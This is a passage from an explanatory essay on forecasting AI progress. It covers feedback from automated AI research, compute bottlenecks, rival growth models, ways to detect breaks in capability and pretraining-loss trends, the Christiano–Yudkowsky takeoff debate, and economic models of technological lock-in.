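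An average since early 2025 also hides a rise. Reported uplift at Anthropic went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Epoch's index would have gained about nine points in that time at its usual rate, so uplift grew by around 13% per point. The true figure is lower because Mythos Preview was above the usual trend. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast doesn't settle whether this will happen, because an r below 1 can also produce a one-off speed-up of that size.

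### Experiments need chips

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. Running the AI researchers also takes computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the stock of chips is fixed, every extra AI researcher leaves slightly less computing power for experiments.

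How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, the quantity that is 0 for left and right shoes. Take a laboratory where the two start out equally important, and give it 100 times as much labour but no more chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

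At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the effort. The loop would start strongly and then stall, whatever r had been in the past.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Laboratories tend to use more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other. In the baseline version of the model, labour could readily replace computing power, but in a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier models, it could not. The main question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. A fixed stock of chips can support many experiments if small tests reliably show what will work in a huge model, but it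 will support fewer and fewer as models grow if only near-full-size tests are informative.

Some evidence supports the pessimistic answer. Algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, by one estimate 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they catch up with the available training compute, and further discoveries don't help until that compute grows.

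They reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing and had little reason to look for anything else. If chips became scarce, or a company told its AI researchers to improve models on fixed hardware, research could focus on methods that get more out of small training runs, as it already does in universities. This is plausible, but we can't test it with past data because computing power grew throughout the period those data cover.

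Laboratories could measure more directly how labour and computing power affect research speed by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, but less so if AI agents supplied the labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

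Another objection is that some work would remain for people even if the AI researchers had all the chips they need. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy as many small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks get, steady progress automates them all by some date. If there is no limit, some work always remains for people, even though machines do a growing share. In AI research, choosing promising directions could be part of that remaining work.

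Partial automation can also produce a temporary spurt. If a kernel, the low-level code that runs a calculation on a chip, already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI agents could make it at most twice as fast. If agents rapidly improved many such routines, the growth rate of A would jump, then drop back as the routines approached their limits. Forecasters who measured the loop during the spurt would overestimate how strong the loop is.

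Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit in an apple harvest. Cunningham and other METR researchers found this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. An agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's curve comes from a single run. A stronger model might also find harder improvements, so the plateau measured in July 2026 limits what that agent could achieve by spending more, but is weak evidence about its successors.

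Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. A task stops being a bottleneck once it is automated. The dispute is then about how fast automation spreads, and the two forecasting models discussed below differ a good deal on this.

### Ideas get harder to find

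In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required an ever larger research effort. If AI research is similar, automated researchers will soon exhaust the easier discoveries. The growth model includes this effect as β, so the effect is a reason to expect a low r, and a calculation that uses r already accounts for it.

History may also be a poor guide to how quickly research effort can grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Once the two totals are of similar size, research effort could grow faster than it did in any earlier industry. The comparison is weaker evidence for fast growth in a loop that runs on a fixed set of chips, because much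 of the growth in AI labour comes from buying more chips.

Davidson and colleagues add two sources of feedback. Better software can help researchers design better chips, which can run better software, and higher economic output can pay for more research on both software and chips. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields led to infinite growth within six years. These wider loops matter if r is slightly below 1, since the software loop alone would then slow down. But they are slower than the software loop because factories take time to build.

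Growth cannot continue all the way to infinity. In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect friction to turn such growth into an S-curve long before that point, but they consider it unknown when the friction would set in. Training data is one possible source of friction, because some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data, and filtering old data brings a gain only once. However, AI systems might help build new training tasks.

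Even an r above 1 would not guarantee superintelligent capabilities across a wide range of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow skills, so AI could improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while its progress at messier work stayed slow. That progress could also speed up if a narrow system discovered, for example, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

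### Two models of the feedback

The AI Futures Model accounts for the help AI gives to research. In a February note for METR (2026), Kwa published a smaller model based on it. Kwa found the original hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon. A different value for one of the original's parameters, which sets how the difficulty of successive time-horizon doublings changes, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

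| | AI Futures Model, as of February 2026 | Kwa's version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Starting point | Time horizon required for an Automated Coder | Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 |
| Limit of automation | Share of coding follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 105%, so it reaches 100% | Share of research approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| Replacing one task with another | Slightly possible | Impossible |
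| Labour and computing power | Slightly worse substitutes than in Cobb-Douglas | Cobb-Douglas |
| Research taste | A separate skill that drives a second phase | Left out |

Kwa writes S for the quality of the software and f for the automated share of research tasks. People work only on the rest, so by Amdahl's law automation multiplies the effective staff by 1/(1 − f). With L for the number of human researchers and C for computing power, the model becomes

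growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

This is the standard model with effort split into labour and computing power. A second equation makes f rise along an S-curve as effective compute, C × S, grows:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which half the tasks are automated, and v is how quickly that share rises with more effective compute. At the middle of Kwa's range for v, raising the share from 50% to 73% takes about 17 times as much effective compute.

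In the median simulation, AI reached 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, in most simulations, AI software was at least 1,000 times as efficient as at the start and research output was 300 to 3,000 times as high. Kwa compares this with the AI Futures Model's fast path, in which superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031.

The feedback in Kwa's model is weak, which is not apparent from the dates alone. When most tasks are automated and both chips and staff are fixed, 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, so the growth rate varies as S^(αv − β) and the counterpart of r is αv/β. The middles of Kwa's ranges are α = 0.21, v = 0.35 and β = 0.65, which give a ratio of only 0.11. Even the values most favourable to feedback give 0.78, so no combination within the ranges produces self-sustaining acceleration. Kwa notes that software growth turned out slower than exponential.

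Automation comes soon in this model anyway because the inputs keep growing. Kwa starts with software improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 a year. Reaching 99% automation from the middle of the estimates for January 2026 takes about two million times as much effective compute. Constant 13-fold growth would reach that level in the autumn of 2031, but slower growth in chips and staff after 2029 delays it. Someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion could accept most of this forecast.

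Two of the differences between the models make feedback much stronger in the AI Futures Model. First, it allows coding to be fully automated, so human coding no longer slows the rest of the work. Kwa's version always leaves some human work, as in Korinek and Suh's case of unlimited complexity. Second, the AI Futures Model has a phase after the Automated Coder in which AI systems develop superhuman research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better choices yield more discoveries from the same chips, so progress can accelerate even when experiments are the bottleneck. Kwa's model lacks this phase, so it can forecast when AI takes over research but little of what happens afterwards.

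The Cobb-Douglas assumption, by contrast, makes Kwa's dates earlier, because it lets enough labour overcome any shortage of chips. Lifland told Kwa that unlimited labour producing unlimited progress was implausible. Kwa answered that a literally infinite workforce could do the training calculations by hand and, more practically, that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period, too little for the choice of formula to matter much.

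Kwa's dates depended most on β and v. Raising β to 0.9 moved the median to 2034, and dates after 2036 required slow automation as well. The spread of dates is narrow partly because Kwa used educated guesses with fairly narrow ranges for the parameters and left out the chance that the model itself is wrong. Kwa put little weight on the exact dates. Researchers cannot test the feedback step against past data either, since AI automated hardly any AI research before 2025. Repeated measurements of uplift would help most, because they would show how much more automation each gain in capability brings.

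### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

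Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI systems first become very good at programming, then take on parts of research and finally run whole research projects. Their predictions diverged after that. University researchers doubted explosive growth more than those at frontier companies did. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split over whether regulators should set red lines, but nearly all wanted more transparency.

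The participants' agreement cannot be used to estimate r, because they may have had different kinds of growth in mind. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for them as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". In the growth model, an r of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, while progress that gets faster each time needs an r above 1. In an earlier METR survey, from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

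The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They did ask participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but six out of every seven researchers invited did not take part. The interviews took place before most of the rise in uplift that Anthropic's staff have reported, so opinions may have shifted since.

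Many participants expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The paper reports that 17 of 25 expected a general move towards internal use, but when asked whether companies would release such systems, only half of the 20 who answered clearly expected them to be withheld. Claude sorted the answers for the second count, and several were too nuanced to fit either side. Participants who expected secrecy mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of chips. One thought that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it more valuable to use internally than to sell to customers. Others thought that companies needing to raise billions every year would have to release their models. If companies do keep their best systems internal, a forecaster who follows only public models will see the effects of the feedback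 late.

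## Recognising and anticipating breaks in a trend

Automated research could bend an anchor trend upwards, but so could a new training method, a burst of spending or a change in the test. When the newest AI systems land well above the trend line, a forecaster has to work out why, because the possible causes imply different dates for superintelligence.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every four months. The trend predicts 32 hours four months from now, but the next leading system reaches 128, two doublings above the line. At least four things could explain that result:

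| What happened | What later results would look like | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump | Horizons double every four months again, from the higher level | Every later date moves eight months earlier |
| A lasting change of rate | Horizons pull further and further away from the old line | Later dates move earlier by more and more |
| A spurt that levels off | Horizons grow more slowly than they did before the spurt | Near dates move earlier, but distant ones may move later |
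| A change in the measuring instrument | Older systems also score higher on the new test | None, once the forecaster corrects the scores |

People can also mistake a jump for a levelling-off. If the two extra doublings arrive over a year instead of overnight, the chart shows a steep stretch followed by a return to the old rate. Someone who compares the latest growth only with the steep stretch sees a slowdown, although growth is as fast as before the jump.

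When a trend jumps after a switch to a new test, forecasters can check whether the test caused the jump by running old systems on it. But measurement can also distort a trend when the test stays the same. If part of a scale is stretched, progress appears to run at the wrong speed as systems pass through that part, and Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes. Epoch AI also points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress on a chart of record-setting models.

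### One line or two

Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon, or a score on an index, and let t be time. Steady growth is a straight line, y = a + bt. A break at date τ adds two terms:

y = a + bt + d × (0 before τ, 1 from τ on) + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here d is the size of a jump and c is the change in slope, so a negative c means slower growth. A computer finds the values that minimise the sum of squared errors.

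The longer formula always fits at least as well, because it can set c and d to zero. A fair comparison therefore needs a penalty for the extra numbers. One common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, gives each formula a score of

n × ln(sum of squared errors / n) + k × ln n

for n models and k fitted numbers, and the lower score wins. Suppose a straight line through 20 models leaves squared errors of 4, and a line with one bend leaves 3. The bend improves the first part of the score by 20 × ln(4/3), or 5.8. Each extra number costs ln 20, or 3.0. If the forecaster named the date of the bend beforehand, the only extra number is c, and the bend wins. If the forecaster searched the data for the best date, τ is a second extra number. The cost rises to 6.0 and the straight line narrowly wins, on exactly the same data.

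Searching a series for a break requires a stricter threshold than testing a date fixed in advance, because chance alone can produce a bend somewhere in the series. At a 5% threshold, a test at one date gives a false alarm 5% of the time, while tests at ten unrelated dates would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correction in 1993. For a change in one parameter, the test statistic has to exceed about 3.8 if the researcher fixed the date in advance, and nearly 9 if the researcher searched the middle 70% of the series.

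New data are a better safeguard against false breaks than any penalty for adding breakpoints. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, they noticed that models released since 2024 seemed to be improving faster than the seven-month doubling trend, but they had only about six such models. Because they reported this possible break at the time, every model released since then has been a test of it.

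That kind of test takes time. Suppose that a new leading model arrives every two months and that its measured horizon is typically off by half a doubling, a smaller error than METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies. A seven-month doubling time means 1.7 doublings a year and a four-month one means 3, so the forecaster is trying to detect a difference of 1.3 doublings a year.

| Time since the suspected break | Models | Margin of error on the new rate |
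|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | ±2.7 doublings a year |
| 12 months | 7 | ±1.1 |
| 24 months | 13 | ±0.4 |

Six months of new models is too little data to distinguish the two rates, and a year is barely enough. In the spring of 2026, many people suspected another acceleration because Claude Opus 4.6 had arrived less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Todd reviewed the evidence and concluded that it was too early to tell, and three models are too few to support much more than that.

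### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful test of the 2024 break. It covered four measures: Epoch's index, METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date.

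Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For its own index, it first fitted each curve to models up to June 2024 and measured the errors over the following six months. It then added one more model and repeated the test. A curve that follows every fluctuation in past data does badly on this test. Epoch also dropped individual models to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

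Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so the break combined a jump with a change of rate. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, which leaves the new rate uncertain. Separating the two kinds of model also relies partly on hindsight, because OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and nobody fitting curves that June would have known to group the models this way.

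WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. The speed-up could therefore have been confined to the kinds of work that developers trained for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and a break is hard to detect when the record on either side of it is short.

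The same break appears on METR's chart as a fall in the doubling time from seven months to about four. The stretched section of METR's scale might explain some of the fall, since the leading models were passing through that section at around the same time, but it probably doesn't explain much. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability, which do not depend on human times in the same way, follow METR's published horizons almost exactly, so they should show the break too.

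Forecasters still disagree about whether the new rate will last. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning may have been a one-time catch-up, which would make the steep stretch a single jump spread over two years. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years gives almost seven doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old rate, so horizons would end up about eleven times as long as the old trend predicted and then go back to doubling every seven months. Alternatively, reasoning models may have opened up a long series of further improvements, in which case the faster rate would continue.

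METR's November results show no slowdown so far, which fits the second explanation better, but they do not identify the cause. According to Epoch, developers began using more computing power to answer questions, did more reinforcement learning and taught models to reason at length, all within the same few months.

A third account, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), attributes the speed-up in Epoch's index to OpenAI alone. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast, overtook the rest, and so became the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. Each company sped up only once, so the frontier never reached four times its original pace.

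If this is right, Anthropic's recent acceleration may come from reinforcement learning gains that arrived a year late, and AI research tools may have contributed less than many people assume. Forecasters can also watch for a second doubling of pace at OpenAI, which would need a new cause because a company can get this catch-up gain only once.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability p, the loss for that piece is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over all pieces. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

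In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022. After a break in February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, the loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

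The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site. The factor is very sensitive to the estimate of OpenAI's old rate, because it is calculated by dividing by that rate, which was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had much the same loss although they came out almost three years apart.

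Mowshowitz also relays a concern about how the loss was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the loss per piece would rise even if the model were just as good. That could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the old trend line too flat, but it could not have produced a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small.

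gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the measurements and explains them by a delay. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of ordinary research, along with computing power that had been waiting for a use, then reached the models within a few months. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. A forecaster who believes this should average over the stall and the burst together. With two years at the old rate and nine months at the new one, METR's lines give an average fall of roughly 0.06 a year, about 2.7 times the old rate.

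Anthropic's data offer some support for gw, whose account implies a milder break at a company that had no stall. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

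The trends in loss and capability also broke at different times. Capabilities sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan explains that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the source of much of that gain. In 2026 the loss trend broke, but according to Techkoll neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index shows a matching change.

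Three METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time. If so, two breaks may have cancelled out in 2026, with pretraining speeding up as the gains from longer reasoning slowed down. The catch-up explanation of 2024 could then be right even though horizons are still growing at the faster rate.

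### Counting discoveries

Benchmarks are designed tests, so it is useful to look for breaks in the pace of actual discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records of discoveries up to mid-August and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. Using one date for every series avoids most of the risk of finding false breaks by trying many dates.

| Series | Earlier rate | 2026 |
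|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Ben Green's list of 100 open mathematical problems | 13 in 2019–2025 | 3 by mid-August, one of them half a problem |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No clear change |

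The break in the security trend is obvious, but its importance is less clear. Reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities months or years after disclosure, so the second figure may still catch up. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones.

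The lists of mathematical problems were too short to provide much evidence. Mathematicians had been solving just under two of Green's problems a year, so about 1.2 solutions would be expected in the eight months to mid-August. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, there is about a one in eight chance of three or more in that time. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. Submissions of combinatorics papers nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

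None of the seven algorithm series had a clear break, including two contests for training small neural networks in which AI had set records. METR found this puzzling, because AI companies had announced many such improvements of their own. Its possible explanations were that people had spent more on finding vulnerabilities, that some problems suit language models better, that companies keep algorithmic discoveries secret, and that poor record-keeping hides a speed-up.

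The evidence from mathematics changed within weeks of METR's count. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, while no earlier year had more than four. That is at least sixteen times the previous record pace, too large an increase to attribute to chance by any reasonable threshold.

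METR's and djbinder's findings are compatible. METR stopped counting in August and used lists on which little happens in a normal year, whereas djbinder counted over six months that include the autumn and used a list of the problems that mathematicians discuss most. In this case, a forecaster who waited for firm evidence of a break would have lost less than four months.

Neither count is easy to extend. OpenAI released hundreds of results on a single day, regardless of when the model found them, so a monthly chart would show a spike that partly reflects a publishing decision. A fixed list of problems also runs out. If AI went on solving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, the next two counts would be 22 and 15. Progress would seem to level off even though the systems had not become any worse at mathematics.

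### How often technologies jump

Forecasters can also use the history of other technologies to estimate roughly how likely a break is before it happens. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, and Katja Grace summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020). The survey measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the longest bridge had been getting 5 metres longer every year and a new one beat the trend by 500 metres, the jump would count as 100 years.

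AI Impacts surveyed past trends and found ten events that clearly advanced at least one measure by more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons, and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Large jumps happen, but they are rare, and probably even rarer than in the survey, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after people suggested they might contain a jump.

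The result also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but they were not clearly ahead of the trend in explosive power per dollar. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, represented less than ten years of progress in error rates in the competition it entered.

Years are an awkward unit for measuring jumps in a field as fast as AI. At a doubling time of four months, ten years of progress means 30 doublings, or a factor of a billion. The imaginary jump from 32 to 128 hours would be worth eight months, far too little for the survey's list, but it could still catch a company before its defences were ready. The survey is therefore evidence against enormous jumps, but not against jumps of a year or two.

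### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether past trends can constrain forecasts of the arrival of powerful AI (*Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, LessWrong).

Christiano expected trends to hold up fairly well because of competition. He argued that before anyone built an AI system that could transform the economy, somebody would be able to build a slightly worse one that was already worth a great deal of money. Investors would pay for it, and the economy would start to change before the better system arrived. In an earlier essay, he had predicted from this argument that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

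Yudkowsky thought trends look smooth mainly because people choose them afterwards. Pretraining loss, for example, may fall steadily for years, but nobody can use it to calculate when a system will first be able to do something new and dangerous. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to spacecraft, and nobody could have predicted this from trends in earlier apes' tools. He also expected regulation and slow-moving industries to keep AI out of much of the economy until very late, so the warning Christiano was counting on might never appear in economic output figures.

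Christiano answered the example from evolution by arguing that natural selection was not optimising for technology, so it could easily miss large gains. AI companies are trying to build useful systems and have strong reasons to take such gains early. The disagreement is therefore about whether thousands of well-funded researchers could still overlook something that makes AI far more powerful at little extra cost.

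Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event on which their probabilities differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in mid-2025. Someone who had thought both men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, a real but small shift from a single question.

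Time horizons have grown more as Christiano would expect, along a fairly smooth line with one bend. Extending the 2025 rate predicted METR's November 2026 result to within one doubling. Particular abilities have been much harder to predict. When OpenAI published its loss data, Yudkowsky wrote, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". The record in mathematics supports him, since a list of problems that had yielded at most four solutions a year yielded 32 in six months.

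It is not yet known whether economic growth will accelerate sharply before AI systems gain decisive power. World output has never grown by about 19% a year, the rate needed to double it in four years. Growth at that rate would be the warning Christiano expects. Yudkowsky will have been right if AI systems gain decisive power while output is still growing at its usual few per cent.

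## How the order of events shapes the outcome

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about which would come first, an economic boom driven by AI or AI systems with decisive power. If the boom comes first, governments will have several years to write laws, train experts and acquire their own AI tools before those systems arrive. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how early events can decide later ones, mostly in the history of ordinary products.

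### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competitors were finding ways to avoid the jams altogether, and some sold a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

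Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, and new typists learnt it because offices had the machines. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of other typewriters began to offer QWERTY too, because they could change the keys cheaply and typists could not easily retrain.

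David identified three causes of this lock-in. Typists' skills had to match the machine, the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread, and people could not easily undo their investment in learning. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert finds the same causes in railways. More than half of the world's routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. The width outlasted the original track and wagons because railways replaced them a few at a time, and each new part had to fit the old ones.

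### An urn with two balls

David compared the spread of a keyboard to drawing balls from an urn, a model named after the mathematician George Pólya. The simplest version starts with one red and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Before the first draw, every final share of red is equally likely, from almost none to almost all.

Suppose the first two draws are red, which happens one time in three. The urn now holds three red balls and one black. The next draw is red with probability ¾, which would make the share of red 4/5, and black with probability ¼, which would make it 3/5. The expected share after that draw is

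¾ × 4/5 + ¼ × 3/5 = ¾

The same calculation works for every later draw, so the expected final share of red is 75%. The chance that black ends up with the majority has fallen from 50% to 12.5%. If the urn had held 50 balls of each colour, two red draws would have raised the expected share of red only from 50% to 51%.

This simple urn settles on some mixture of the two colours. A single winner, as with keyboards, emerges only if the leading colour's chance of being drawn exceeds its share of the balls. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of its balls, three red balls and one black give red a 90% chance on the next draw instead of 75%. One colour then eventually takes over almost the whole urn, but nobody can tell at the start which one.

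The urn leaves out the effect of order, which can matter in AI. Drawing red, red, black produces the same urn as drawing black, red, red, so a forecaster only needs to count the balls. A security patch, by contrast, prevents an attack only if it comes first.

### Does a bad choice last?

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which technologies improve as more people adopt them. In a simple version that Puffert describes, half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Buyers value their preferred technology 2 points more than the other, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 point to its value. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even the buyers who prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. If the two kinds of buyer arrive at random, one technology locks in after about 440 purchases on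 average, and each is equally likely to win.

Neither technology is better in that version. In a second version, B is worse at first but improves faster:

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next buyer | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next buyer | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A because it gives 10 points and B gives 4, and every later buyer does the same. Once 90 people have adopted A, the next buyer gets 19 points, but could have gotten 31 from B if those 90 people had adopted B instead.

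The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that anyone who could see this table could make money by preventing the mistake. The owner of B could pay the first buyer 6 points to choose it, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 buyers, the owner would have paid 63 points in total, and B would be as attractive as A with no users. The owner could then charge for B's growing advantage and recover all 63 points by the 41st buyer.

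Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the evidence about keyboards. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis considered those experiments dubious and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. They argued that nobody had demonstrated a case of harmful lock-in that someone could profitably have fixed. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan that also found no case in which a market stayed with an inferior product.

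David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that their classification of path dependence was of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. Puffert adds that people choosing a new technology usually cannot see the table. If they know only the first column, the owner of B has no reason to pay anyone to use it.

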